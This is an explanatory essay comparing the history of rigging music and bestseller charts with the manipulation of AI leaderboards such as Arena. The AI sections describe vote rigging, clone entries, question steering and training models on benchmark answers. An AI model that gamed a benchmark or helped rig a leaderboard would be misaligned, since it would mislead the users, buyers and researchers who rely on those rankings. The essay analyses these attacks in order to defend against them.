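# Defending AI leaderboards against coordinated manipulation: what sales charts learned from chart rigging

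## How charts and AI leaderboards turn many small choices into a ranking

A sales chart regularly ranks records or books by how many copies people bought in a given period, usually a week. Music charts now also count streams, which are plays on services such as Spotify. An AI leaderboard ranks AI models, most often the language models behind chatbots, either by the votes of people who compare their answers or by their scores on a fixed test. Both kinds of list use counting rules to turn a very large number of small events, such as purchases or votes, into a ranking, and people are tempted to add events of their own. Labels, managers and fans have tried for decades to push records up the charts, and the chart compilers (the organisations that collect the data, set the rules and publish the result) have accumulated countermeasures. AI leaderboards are much newer, and the people who run them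 now face many of the same problems.

### What a sales chart counts

Official Charts, which compiles the British charts, collects daily sales and streaming data from 8,000 sources and says it covers more than 99% of singles consumption. The chart week runs from Friday through Thursday. To combine streams with sales, the company counts 100 streams by paying subscribers, or 600 streams on free, ad-funded services, as one sale. Remixes, live recordings and sped-up versions all count towards the same song's total.

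Music Week's *Charts analysis* for one week put "Golden", from the Netflix film *KPop Demon Hunters*, at number one with 66,682 units. Only 1,899 were downloads. The other 64,783 came from streams, which at 100 or more plays per unit means at least 6.5 million plays. The song's lead over the runner-up was 3.18%, or roughly 2,050 units. The runner-up could have closed that gap with about 2,050 more downloads, 205,000 more subscriber streams or 1.2 million more free streams. The exchange rate therefore also determines which kind of false activity would be cheapest.

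Compilers change these rates. Luminate's *Equivalent weighting* lists the American rates, which are used for the charts in the trade magazine Billboard. Since the first week of 2026, 1,000 subscriber streams or 2,500 ad-supported streams have counted as one album sale, down from 1,250 and 3,750. The change raised the value of an ad-supported stream from a third of a subscriber stream to two fifths. The same week of listening could therefore produce a different ranking under the new rates than under the old ones.

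Some charts are also estimates. ARIA (2026), the Australian record industry's trade body, describes its method in its charts code. Labels first register their releases and report any planned promotions. Shops and streaming services then send in their data, and ARIA's staff check the files for odd patterns. Because the physical sales come from a sample of shops, ARIA scales them up to match national wholesale shipments. Finally, it converts streams into sales. If an artist signs albums in a sampled shop, scaling up those sales would add sales for shops that had no signing, so ARIA flags sales from such events and leaves them unscaled.

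### What an AI leaderboard counts

AI leaderboards come in two main types. A public benchmark ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, such as several thousand multiple-choice questions with known answers. An AI arena is a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues for the arena type. Fixed tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but their questions stay the same, so they can leak into the data companies use to train new models, which researchers call contamination. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot also have no single right answer to score against. An arena avoids both problems by having the public supply new questions and judge the answers, but its operators have to trust the public.

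The site that Chiang and colleagues described is now the largest arena and is called Arena. Each comparison, which the site calls a battle, begins when a visitor types a prompt. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat, and votes on models whose names the visitor could already see don't affect the ranking. Anonymity stops people from voting for a brand. To protect it, Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that named a model or its maker.

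Arena applies several more rules between the vote and the published rank. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since 30 April, gives most public models a roughly equal chance of appearing in a battle, with extra battles for new and leading ones. Arena then reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not favour any model. It lists a model only once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Companies may also test unreleased models under code names. If such a model later goes public, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes.

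### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number. The method looks for the set of numbers that, taken together, best predicts all the recorded votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the link between scores and votes on the scale that Arena borrowed from chess ratings. If A's score is d points above B's, then

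P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 0, the chance is one half. With a lead of 15 points, 10^(−15/400) is about 0.917, so the chance is 1/1.917, or about 52%. With a lead of 56 points, the chance is 1/1.724, or about 58%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction.

Because the method fits all the scores at once, a vote between B and C can also change A's score. If new votes raise B's score, A's earlier wins over B count for more, and A's score goes up a little too. Min and colleagues exploited this effect in their simulated attacks.

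The leading models now sit very close together. IT之家, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology news site, gave Arena's text ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score and margin of error | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claude-fable-5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | claude-opus-4-6-high | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | claude-fable-5.1-max (new) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
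| 4 | claude-opus-4-7-high | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | muse-spark-1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 6 | claude-opus-4-6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 |
| 7 | claude-opus-4-7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 |
| 8 | gemini-3.8-flash-high (new) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
| 9 | claude-opus-5-high | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | muse-spark-1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

Fifteen points separate first place from tenth, so the leader would win about 52 of a hundred battles between those two models. The gap is still small further down the list. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) reported in March that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points. By September the twentieth model stood at 1482, just 25 points behind the leader, which gives the leader a win rate of about 54% under the formula.

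The margins of error are wide by comparison. The fifth-place model could plausibly have had any score from 1489 to 1509, a range that covers the scores of every model from first place to twelfth. New entries can also push a model down the ranking even if voters think no less of it. That week, muse-spark-1.1 fell from eighth to tenth, the same drop that two new models entering above it would produce.

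A rough calculation shows how few votes can change a ranking. Between evenly matched models, one point of score is worth about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. The newcomer in third place trailed the leader by three points and had 2,906 votes, so turning about a dozen of its losses into wins would have brought it level. The second-place model trailed by only two points, but it had 72,099 votes and would have needed around 200 changed. These estimates treat the other models' scores as fixed, which is not quite right. The newcomer's margin of error was 11 points, equivalent to more than forty votes, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether a shift of a dozen votes was manipulation or chance.

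### What is at stake

A difference of a place or two matters because people act on the rankings. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) say in *Leaderboard Hacking* that arena rankings influence which models people choose, how much publicity and funding companies get, and ultimately their revenue. Hays and colleagues say the rankings also influence organisations that buy AI systems and researchers who use them to judge which development techniques are promising.

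Arena's history suggests how seriously people take it. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. By January 2024 it had collected around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, on more than 50 models. In the September 2026 ranking, four models had over 60,000 votes each. Two of the Berkeley researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, founded a company with the professor Ion Stoica, and it incorporated in April 2025. The Next Web (2026) called its leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its annualised revenue was $30 million, and at $3.1 billion in October, when revenue was above $100 million.

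Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI companies whose models it ranks. The British charts have similar ties, since record labels, retailers and streaming services jointly own them.

### Promotion, fan campaigns and manipulation

Labels advertise, artists sign albums in shops, and AI companies publicise their launches to climb the rankings, and few people would call any of this cheating. The Official Charts Company's *Rules for Chart Eligibility* (2023), which cover British albums, require each purchase or stream to come from "a genuine transaction by a genuine consumer". They forbid, for example, making multiple purchases on behalf of other people and offering a shop money on condition that an album reaches a certain position. Labels may otherwise market their records however they like.

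The same rule also bans, much more loosely, anything that "distorts" the chart by moving an album above the position it would otherwise achieve. Taken literally, that comes close to banning advertising. In practice, the compiler has to rely mostly on the rule's list of examples and use its discretion for everything else. ARIA adds a useful test of whether anyone gave notice. When a shop's sales jump, ARIA checks the jump against the promotions that labels have reported. If nobody can adequately explain it, staff can throw out the abnormal sales or the shop's whole file for the week.

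Honest fan campaigns come closest to manipulation. billboardskz (2026), which appears to be a fan-run page, explained how much weight Billboard's new formula gives to paid and free streams. Fans who follow such advice, spend their own money and listen to the music are genuine consumers, however well organised they are, but a fan who buys forty copies in the names of forty absent friends is not. Buying the same album on several colours of vinyl falls in between. British album rules let a label combine sales of any number of formats, so a fan can do this openly and add to the total each time.

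On an arena, the line between enthusiasm and manipulation falls in a different place, because voters do not know which model wrote the answers they are reading. Arena does not limit how many votes one person may cast, and a company can urge its admirers to vote. As long as they judge the answers blind, their loyalty should make little difference. Enthusiasm becomes manipulation when voters work out which model is which and vote for their favourite regardless of what it wrote. A singer's fans do not have to work this out, because the singer's name is on the record sleeve. For a benchmark, the corresponding line is between teaching a model mathematics and training it on the answers to the test.

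### Where a ranking can be attacked

Manipulators can target three parts of a ranking: the people who buy or vote, the entries, and the process that determines what counts.

The most familiar attacks work through buyers and voters. On a music chart, attackers use bulk buying (buying many copies to raise a position) or stream farming (using bots, hijacked accounts or paid listeners to produce plays). On an arena, they submit votes that do not reflect anyone's real preference. A public benchmark has no buyers or voters, so it cannot be attacked this way.

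Labels and AI companies can manipulate a ranking through what they enter, even when every buyer and voter is honest. A label can bundle an album with a concert ticket, so that people who wanted the ticket count as buyers of the album. An AI company can enter clones, which are copies or near-copies of one model. Each clone collects its own votes, so chance affects each score separately, and Hays and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions entering clones improves the company's best rank. A company gains a similar advantage when it tests many versions on a benchmark and reports only the best score.

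Of the three places to attack, the choice of what gets counted is the least visible. The British chart rules forbid anyone to interfere with the equipment that records sales or to submit false data. An arena lets visitors choose the questions, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that somebody can steer them towards a language or subject in which a favoured model does well, then vote sincerely on every answer. In their tests on public vote data, attacks at each of the three places raised models' ranks. On a benchmark, the weak spot is the question set, since a model trained on the answers will score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

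### Four families of defence

Chart compilers and leaderboard operators defend themselves in four main ways. Weighting means counting some sales, streams or votes for more than others. The British chart, for example, counts 600 free streams as one sale, although compilers introduced such rates mainly to reflect the different value of different kinds of listening, and any protection they give is partly a by-product. A disclosure mark beside an entry warns readers how it reached its position, as Arena's "preliminary" label does. An eligibility rule is a condition that a sale, vote or entry must meet before it counts. Under its *Chart Rules*, Britain's Official Charts Company still tracks the sales of a properly registered release that breaks the eligibility rules, but leaves the release out of the charts. An audit is a check of the underlying records, by the compiler or an outsider, for activity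 that should not count, such as ARIA's weekly tests for odd sales patterns.

Weighting can lower the reward for cheating without anyone having to find the cheat, but it also discounts honest people who use the cheaper channel. Eligibility rules are clear and easy to apply, which also makes them easy to get around. Disclosure marks leave the rank unchanged and rely on readers to notice them. Audits need good records and someone with access to them.

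### What the evidence can show

The evidence on whether these defences work is uneven. A rulebook is good evidence of what a chart compiler feared and banned, but not of what happened afterwards. Known cases provide some evidence of that, though they cover only people who got caught. When a compiler changes a rule on a known date, researchers can compare the charts before and after, but listening habits and release plans change too. Prosecutions can show how much money and machinery stream farming involves, but the defendants investigators identify may not be typical.

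Much of the evidence on AI arenas comes from simulation. Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes, partly to avoid contaminating the live ranking. Simulation lets researchers measure exactly what a false vote does, but only under assumptions about how much an attacker knows and how the site responds. Theoretical work relies even more on assumptions. Hays and colleagues assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model supposes. This assumption favours the present system, so a weakness that appears even then deserves attention. A defence that works under the same assumption still needs to be tested on real voters.

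Audits of live leaderboards examine real companies and real votes, but outsiders depend on the data that operators release, and Arena publishes only a fraction of its data. Unlike people who study charts, researchers who run benchmark experiments can know for certain which scores are false before they test a defence, because they can deliberately train a model on the test answers.

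## What rulebooks and known cases show about bulk buying

In the British record business, "hyping" means pushing a single up the chart with copies that no fan wanted, or with sales that never took place. *At the Sign of the Swingin' Symbol*, Osborne's history of chart manipulation in Britain, traces the practice to how compilers gathered their figures. When the New Musical Express launched the first British sales chart in 1952, its staff asked 25 shops what was selling. By the mid-1960s another paper, Melody Maker, was surveying 250 shops. Only about half the questionnaires came back, and they ranked the best sellers without giving sales figures that could be checked. The unified chart that the British Market Research Bureau began compiling in 1969 still drew on only 7% of record shops.

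Staff in those shops recorded each sale by hand in a diary, and motorcycle couriers collected the diaries. The compilers tried to keep the list of shops secret, but Osborne calls it an open secret. Anyone who knew the list could falsify the diaries or buy records in those shops. Labels and managers offered shop staff money, gifts and free stock. The son of the manager Don Arden has described how his father's agents got shops to raise the figures for Arden's acts and lower those of their rivals.

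In 1978 the promoter Julian Beauchamp described his buying method to the press. *Julian Beauchamp*, a page on a Harry Nilsson fan site, summarises the newspaper reports. Beauchamp admitted that clients had hired him to hype more than 30 records. He sent buyers, mostly students and housewives, to shops on a list of 375, and as few as 200 to 400 copies could put a single in the Top 50. He saw nothing illegal in it and called it "a fairly normal marketing operation".

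Two years later the television programme *World in Action* accused record companies of falsifying the diaries. Music Week's *MW calls for chart hyping probe* (1980) gives the main allegations. A former salesman for the label WEA claimed to have seen an executive fill in four shops' diaries at the company's office. According to the programme, one single reached the chart shortly after shops nationwide had ordered just 82 copies. WEA's managing director also chaired the British Phonographic Industry (BPI), the labels' trade body, which was responsible for policing the chart.

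The BPI, the retailers' association, the chart compiler and Music Week itself then formed a committee of enquiry. After six weeks it found "widespread infringement" of the industry's code of conduct, according to Music Week's *Report uncovers 'widespread infringement' of BPI Code* (1980). It did not think that false diary entries were common, and it recommended no expulsions because it could not show that any company had made manipulation its policy. But it found that salesmen had a plain motive, since a significant part of their extra income came from bonuses their companies paid when a record reached even a minor chart place. The committee asked companies to stop paying these bonuses, and the BPI resolved to add substantial sanctions to its code. Outsiders could not judge how thorough the enquiry had been. Record Business (1980), another trade paper, complained that the BPI would not show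 the report even to its own members.

### Why a small panel is cheap to corrupt

Suppose that 7% of shops report their sales, and that they sell 7% of all records. Every copy they report then stands for about 14 copies sold nationally. If a single needs 5,000 sales in a week to enter the chart, it needs only 350 in the reporting shops. On a panel of 375 shops that is about one copy per shop, which no shopkeeper would find odd. In general,

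copies needed = share of sales covered × national sales needed for that place.

Beauchamp's 200 to 400 copies would correspond to national sales of roughly 2,900 to 5,700. This is a rough check because the 7% figure comes from 1971 and the reporting shops were probably busier than average, so each copy would represent fewer national sales.

Compilers with a small panel also rely heavily on keeping the list of shops secret, and they have little other protection once it leaks. Adding shops makes a chart fairer even when nobody cheats, because a small panel misrepresents honest buyers. Osborne notes that reggae and Asian records sold well in local shops that did not report to the chart, so the Top 40 did not reflect their real popularity.

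### What barcodes changed

In January 1983 the polling company Gallup took over the British charts and replaced the diaries with a computerised system that collected sales data by telephone line. Official Charts Company's *Official Charts History* lists minimising hyping as one aim of the change. Gallup doubled the panel to 500 shops in 1987 and brought in barcode scanners. It also telephoned shops outside the panel to check on records that were climbing. Hypers continued to target the reporting shops.

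The new system made odd sales easier to spot. On 4 April 1991 Gallup told the BPI about irregular sales of three singles, and a BPI committee concluded that someone had bought copies of one of them, "More" by The High, to raise its chart position. Music Week's *Hypers face £50,000 fine* (1991) reports that the committee found nothing to link the purchases to the band's label, London Records. The committee still fined London £50,000, with expulsion from the BPI if it did not pay, and accused it of refusing to cooperate, which London denied. Another label, Rhythm King, was fined £5,000, of which £3,000 was suspended. According to Music Week's *Hype windfall for Brit School* (1991), London eventually paid the money as a donation to an industry-funded school.

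Billboard used to compile its American album chart by telephoning record shops and asking what was selling. On 25 May 1991 it switched to barcode data from a company called SoundScan (The Ringer, 2021). Within weeks Skid Row's *Slave to the Grind* became only the seventh album ever to enter the chart at number one, which The Ringer attributes to the new counting method. If so, the telephone reports had been a poor guide to albums' first-week sales.

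Billboard gained much of its protection against chart rigging from a product that SoundScan had designed for market research and did not sell mainly as fraud prevention. SoundScan offered record labels a $7 million system for tracking their sales, but the labels balked at the price. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that SoundScan had already signed six of the largest retail chains, paying them to report exclusively to it.

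Barcodes did not stop shops from sending in false figures. In February 1993 SoundScan noticed that a small independent retailer in Raleigh, North Carolina, had reported selling 20 times as many copies of one single as the large chain stores in New York or Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the shop had falsified its figures for four singles, the first attempt at manipulation that SoundScan acknowledged. SoundScan now had actual numbers from much larger stores to compare with the shop's figures, though it might have missed a smaller exaggeration.

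The British panel also kept growing. O'Brien's 1996 newspaper article *Into the limelight by any means necessary* put it at 1,900 shops, about 60% of all record outlets. One hired buyer told O'Brien that he earned £1 for each single and up to £500 in a good week. A record plugger estimated that a single needed about 10,000 sales to reach the bottom of the chart. If the reporting shops accounted for 60% of sales, a hyper whose record had no real sales would have had to buy 6,000 copies from them, paying £6,000 in fees plus the price of the records. In practice a hyper would only have topped up real sales, but the cost had still risen far above that of Beauchamp's few hundred copies. The buyers also had to spread their purchases over many more shops, while software at the retail chain HMV looked for abnormal patterns.

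The BPI announced the results of another investigation in February 1996. It had hired a private investigator, and record dealers had reported suspicious purchases to the enquiry. Music Week's *Hypers warned off* (1996) reports that the BPI fined two labels, Edel and Castle, £30,000 each over attempts to hype their records, and that both denied the charges. It could not fine a third label, Love This Records, which was not a member. The BPI suspected a poster firm of doing the buying. The firm said it had bought the records for market research and sued to get them back.

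The chart compiler had meanwhile removed the suspect shops' data from the sample. The BPI's legal adviser said none of the records had benefited from the alleged buying, while O'Brien found that one of the seven had reached the Top 40. Both can be true, since the record may have got there on honest sales after the compiler took out the doubtful ones. If so, the audit protected the chart before the investigators had settled who was to blame.

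Osborne attributes much of the decline of hyping to a change in how shops ordered stock. In the 1990s the head offices of the big chains began using barcode data to order for all their branches at once. Buying up a record in a few branches no longer had much effect on how many copies the chain stocked. Other changes over the same years included the size of the panel, the software and, later, the arrival of downloads, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

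Some charts that count nearly all sales still use panels of sampled shops. Official Charts Company's *The chart retailers* explains that the British charts cover about 95% of the album market and nearly all singles, but that the figures for independent shops come from a sample of just over 100. The compiler scales these figures up to represent all the independents, so a copy bought in a sampled shop can still count more than once. The company still keeps the names of reporting shops confidential. ARIA publishes the names of its data providers, but it addresses the same weakness by not scaling up sales from special promotions.

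### Cases that nobody caught

All these cases came to light because someone noticed odd sales, talked to a journalist or tipped off an investigator, so they do not show how often hyping succeeded. Between the fines of 1991 and 1996 the BPI punished nobody for hyping, which could mean that labels had stopped or that they had become more careful. Arden's son said that his father limited his activity partly to avoid suspicion. Hypers that careful would rarely be caught, so the known cases would mostly involve clumsy ones.

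In 1996 the BPI's legal adviser saw no evidence that hyping was widespread, but Trevor Dann, head of music at BBC Radio 1, told O'Brien that it was more common than people admitted. Dann guessed that labels did it because they thought everyone else did. O'Brien suspected that small labels were more likely to get caught, partly because large ones could spend heavily on legal promotion.

Statistics can point to suspicious periods even when nobody has confessed. *Investigating Fraud on the Billboard Charts*, an article in the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher, looks at how long records stayed at number one in America. From 1958 to 1970, only about 27% of number ones lasted a single week, and two or three weeks was typical. By the mid-1970s, the average had fallen to nearly a week and a half. Manipulation could explain the drop if promoters could push a record to the top but not keep it there.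 A change in how radio stations or labels promoted new records could also explain it. To estimate how many cheats went undetected, researchers would need an independent way of finding them, and historical charts rarely offer one.

### What the rulebooks allow compilers to do

The Irish and New Zealand rules start from nearly the same "genuine transaction" test as the British album rules, though New Zealand's rules use "consumption" instead of "transaction". Ireland's trade body sets out the test for singles in IRMA (2021) and for albums in IRMA (2019), in wording that closely follows the British rules. None of the rulebooks defines "genuine" except through examples of what is not genuine, and the three lists of examples largely overlap.

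Recorded Music NZ (2025), which compiles the New Zealand charts, goes further and excludes copies bought in bulk to sell or give away elsewhere. One of its examples is a bulk sale to people making insurance claims. An insurer that replaces a stolen record collection is not trying to influence the charts, but its order would still distort them. The rule therefore covers innocent purchases too, so the compiler does not have to prove bad intent.

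The British rules also require little evidence for action. If the Official Charts Company has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the rule on genuine transactions, it can remove the irregular sales or exclude the whole album at once, without first identifying the buyer. This matters because, as the London Records case showed, investigators may establish that someone bought records to raise a chart position without finding out who arranged it.

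Removing only the irregular sales leaves an honest artist's record in the chart position that real buyers would have given it. Excluding the album is a stronger deterrent, but it could punish an artist for something an overenthusiastic manager or even a rival did. Under the British rules, the compiler chooses between the two remedies. It can also drop a shop whose data it believes to be inaccurate or misleading, which can remove honest customers' purchases along with the false ones.

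When the Official Charts Company excludes an album, it must write to the label, the distributor and the trade bodies for labels and retailers on the next working day. When it removes only some sales, it must tell one or both trade bodies but need not tell the label. Neither rule requires a public announcement, so chart readers may never learn that a record's total has changed, or why.

The rulebooks differ more in who can challenge a decision:

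| | Britain (albums) | Ireland | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Official Charts Company | Official Charts Company | Chart staff at Recorded Music NZ |
| Final decision | The company's board | IRMA's Council of Inquiry | Chart Committee |
| How a label can get a review | The company may refer a question upwards at its discretion | The label can apply to the Council | The label objects in writing, and the chart administrator may pass it on |
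| Penalties in the chart rules | Removal of sales; exclusion of an album or shop | Removal of sales; exclusion of a record or shop | The same, plus suspensions and public censure |

Irish labels have the clearest right of appeal. In New Zealand, committee members have 48 hours to vote yes or no, and the result stays confidential unless the committee agrees to release it. The committee includes at least four representatives of record companies and other rights holders. A member whose company made the complaint stands down, but the rule does not mention members whose company is the subject of the complaint.

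New Zealand also has the most detailed penalties. A shop that falsifies its data usually loses its reporting status for a month on a first offence, and can lose it permanently for repeat offences. The committee can reduce a label's sales in later weeks as well as the current one. The British chart rules contain no fines. The fines of the 1990s came from the BPI's separate code of conduct, which is why Love This Records escaped one. A compiler can remove anyone's sales from its own chart, but it needs some other authority, such as a membership agreement, to fine anyone.

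In all three countries, people from the record industry have a large say in judging their own industry. Osborne quotes a complaint from 1980 that the labels "sat in judgement on themselves", and the BPI replied at the time that it saw nothing wrong with this. Labels have a reason to police one another, since each loses when a rival cheats, and they know the tricks. They may also prefer to keep embarrassing cases quiet. With so few published decisions, outsiders cannot tell which motive is usually stronger.

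### Bestseller lists and the dagger

The New York Times compiles its bestseller lists from the reports of a confidential group of bookshops and other sellers, weighted to represent shops across the country. This method resembles that of the old British singles chart. In August 1995 Willy Stern reported in BusinessWeek, under the headline *Did Dirty Tricks Create a Best-Seller?*, that the consultants Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema had arranged to buy more than 10,000 copies of their own book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, in small orders through many shops around the country. The book spent 15 weeks on the Times list. Treacy and Wiersema denied trying to manipulate the list.

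After the scandal, the Times began to print a dagger beside a book when shops reported bulk orders for it. Companies, churches and schools often buy books in bulk for people who will read them, so a dagger does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated. The book keeps its place on the list, and readers can decide how much weight to give its rank. This works only if shops recognise bulk orders and report them.

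ResultSource, a marketing company, sold a way around that. Warren Cole Smith reported in World magazine in March 2014 that Mars Hill Church in Seattle had paid the company at least $210,000 to get *Real Marriage*, by its pastor Mark Driscoll and his wife Grace, onto the Times list. The contract provided for thousands of purchases that would look like separate orders from individual readers. The book reached number one on the advice list in January 2012 and dropped out a week later. Driscoll later apologised and said that manipulating a sales reporting system was wrong.

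In August 2017 *Handbook for Mortals*, a first novel by Lani Sarem, entered the Times young adult list at number one, though hardly anyone in that part of the book trade had heard of it. Other authors questioned its ranking online. Booksellers said callers had asked whether their shop reported to the Times before placing large orders, some of which seemed to stay just below the size a shop would report as bulk. Sarem said the books were for sale at fan conventions. The Times investigated, decided within about a day that the sales did not meet its criteria, and published a corrected list without the book.

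These cases give little reason to think the dagger deterred determined buyers. The ResultSource purchases, and apparently some of the *Handbook for Mortals* orders, took a form that would avoid it. Other buyers accepted the mark. In 2019 *Triggered*, by Donald Trump Jr., entered the nonfiction list at number one with a dagger. Federal filings later showed that the Republican National Committee had spent nearly $100,000 with a bookselling chain shortly before publication. The mark may still have discouraged less committed authors, whose decisions not to buy in bulk would not have made the news. It also made cheating slightly harder, because someone who wants an unmarked place has to split up and disguise the orders.

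Whether a dagger reduces a book's sales is also unclear, and no published study seems to have measured it. Comparing sales before and after the dagger would mislead, because sales usually fall the week after a bulk purchase whether or not the Times marks the book. Researchers would need to compare similar books with similar bulk orders, some with a dagger and some without. Shops' uneven reporting may have produced such pairs, but only the Times has the records to find them.

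In the *Handbook for Mortals* case, the Times used another remedy by removing the book from its list. This took away the benefit the buyers would have wanted, much as British compilers do when they strike out irregular sales. The Times acted quickly because outsiders had noticed the problem and contacted bookshops. A less conspicuous book, say at number nine, might not have attracted as much attention.

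### Whether a false rank pays

Hypers usually bought copies to get a record heard, and did not expect to take it to number one. Osborne quotes a radio producer, Phil Swern, who believed the public would not buy a record it disliked however much anyone manipulated the chart. But Swern also said that a single entering at number 39 would make radio stations a bit more interested, so they might start to play it. In America, radio stations, shops and concert promoters all used Billboard's album chart to help decide which acts to push, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

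This effect is hard to measure because good records both rank high and sell well afterwards. In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (2007), the economist Alan Sorensen separated the effect of being listed from a book's own appeal, using nearly complete weekly sales figures for hardcover novels from 2001 and 2002. Because the Times worked from a sample, its list sometimes left out a novel that had outsold others on it. Sorensen could therefore compare books with similar sales, only some of which had made the list. Appearing on it raised sales by roughly 13 or 14% on average. Famous authors gained almost nothing, while sales of first novels rose by more than half.

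A place on the list can bring an unknown author real readers, but it may not repay the cost of buying thousands of copies. Soren Kaplan's *Leapfrogging*, another book that ResultSource had promoted, entered the Wall Street Journal's business list in August 2012, and its sales fell by 99% the following week. However, the main reward often comes from outside book sales. A consultant who can call himself a bestselling author may charge more for speeches and attract more clients, and sales data don't include that income.

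Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effect of a false ranking in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They built a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Downloads by the first 2,200 or so visitors produced a genuine ranking. The researchers then reversed that ranking for some later visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to have the most downloads. Other visitors still saw the true counts.

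Most songs kept at least part of their false position. Visitors tended to try the songs that seemed popular, and some then downloaded them, which made the false popularity partly real. The very best songs climbed back over time, even from the bottom. These results fit Swern's view that manipulation could not make the public love a bad record, but they also support the hypers' belief that many middling records would benefit from a push.

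The experiment differs from a real chart in several ways. The songs cost nothing, nobody had heard of the bands, and visitors had little to guide them except the download counts. Sorensen's results suggest that a ranking matters much less once people know the names on it. Salganik and Watts also reversed the whole list, whereas a hyper usually moves one record a few places. Visitors who saw the inverted ranking downloaded fewer songs in total than those who saw the true one, but a hyper would not bear that loss.

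## What Billboard's rule changes show about bundling

Hyping a record means paying for copies that nobody wants. By the late 2010s, American artists were raising their sales more cheaply by bundling new albums with concert tickets and T-shirts that their fans already wanted. Billboard counted each bundled album as a sale. The buyers were real people spending their own money, so a test of genuine transactions like the British one would have caught few of these sales. Billboard changed its bundling rules three times between 2020 and 2023, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

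### How a shirt became an album sale

The Billboard 200, the main American album chart, combines sales and streams. When 1,250 subscriber streams counted as one sale, a subscriber would have had to play a 12-song album in full about 104 times to help it as much as someone who bought a shirt with a download attached. The download cost the artist almost nothing to supply.

An album bundled with a concert ticket counted only if the fan redeemed it. The trade paper HITS Daily Double complained in *A Bundle of Trouble* that merchandise had no such requirement, so an album sold with a shirt counted even if the buyer never opened the download. Unnamed insiders told the paper that some sellers took orders from fake email accounts, bought in bulk, for shirts they never printed. This shows where the rule was weak, but not how often anyone exploited it.

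Bundles also mattered more as ordinary sales shrank. American album sales fell by 18.7% in 2019, after falling by at least 10% in each of the previous three years, according to Billboard's announcement, reproduced in Pollack Media's *Billboard Announces New Chart Rules*. Sales in 2019 were therefore at least 40% below their 2015 level, so the same number of bundled copies could lift an album further up the chart. By The New York Times's count, bundles helped 18 of the 39 albums that reached number one in 2018. According to Headline Planet's *Billboard's New Bundle Policy Has Issues, Doesn't Address The Real Problem* (2019), nearly every number one that year had used a bundle by late 2019. Some of these albums would have reached number one anyway.

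### The dispute over DJ Khaled's energy drinks

In May 2019, Tyler, the Creator's *Igor* and DJ Khaled's *Father of Asahd* competed for number one. Tyler sold *Igor* with clothes and mock election lawn signs. Khaled's album came with energy drinks on Shop.com, Market America's site. Stereogum's *DJ Khaled's Energy Drink Bundles May Have Cost Him A #1 Album*, which relays the New York Times's reporting, describes a company blog post that urged members to order a dozen packages and "push DJ Khaled and Market America to #1!"

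Billboard took nearly a week to decide which sales were valid. It threw out most of Khaled's bundled sales and accepted enough of Tyler's for *Igor* to win. Know Your Meme's *DJ Khaled Billboard Chart Controversy* gives totals of roughly 165,000 units for Tyler, including 74,000 album sales, and 136,000 for Khaled, including 34,000 album sales. If those figures are right, Khaled led by about 11,000 units before album sales were counted, so the ruling on bundles could easily have decided the result.

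Khaled threatened to sue. The Independent reported a claim that Billboard had disqualified 100,000 sales after reportedly agreeing to count downloads from the bundle. A Billboard source quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *'Monster' US charts fallout* denied the figure but acknowledged "strange anomalies in the data". Khaled had lost by about 29,000 units, so disqualifying far fewer than 100,000 sales could still have cost him first place.

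Deanna Brown, the president of Billboard's parent group, explained that an organisation had encouraged its members to buy by promising them "material and organizational benefits". Billboard was therefore objecting to organised bulk buying, an objection that would have applied equally to shirts. The ruling did not settle whether someone who buys a lawn sign wants the album that comes with it. Billboard also ruled after the sales were in, when any decision would help one artist and hurt the other.

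### The rules of January 2020

Billboard announced new conditions in November 2019, and they took effect on 3 January 2020. Stereogum's *Billboard Announces New Rules For Merchandise/Album Bundles* (2019) quotes them in full.

Billboard required every item in a bundle to be on sale separately, at the same time and on the same website, so someone who wanted only the shirt could buy it alone. Headline Planet pointed out that the artist still controlled the shop. An artist could advertise only the bundle, put the separate shirt at the bottom of the page or let it go out of stock.

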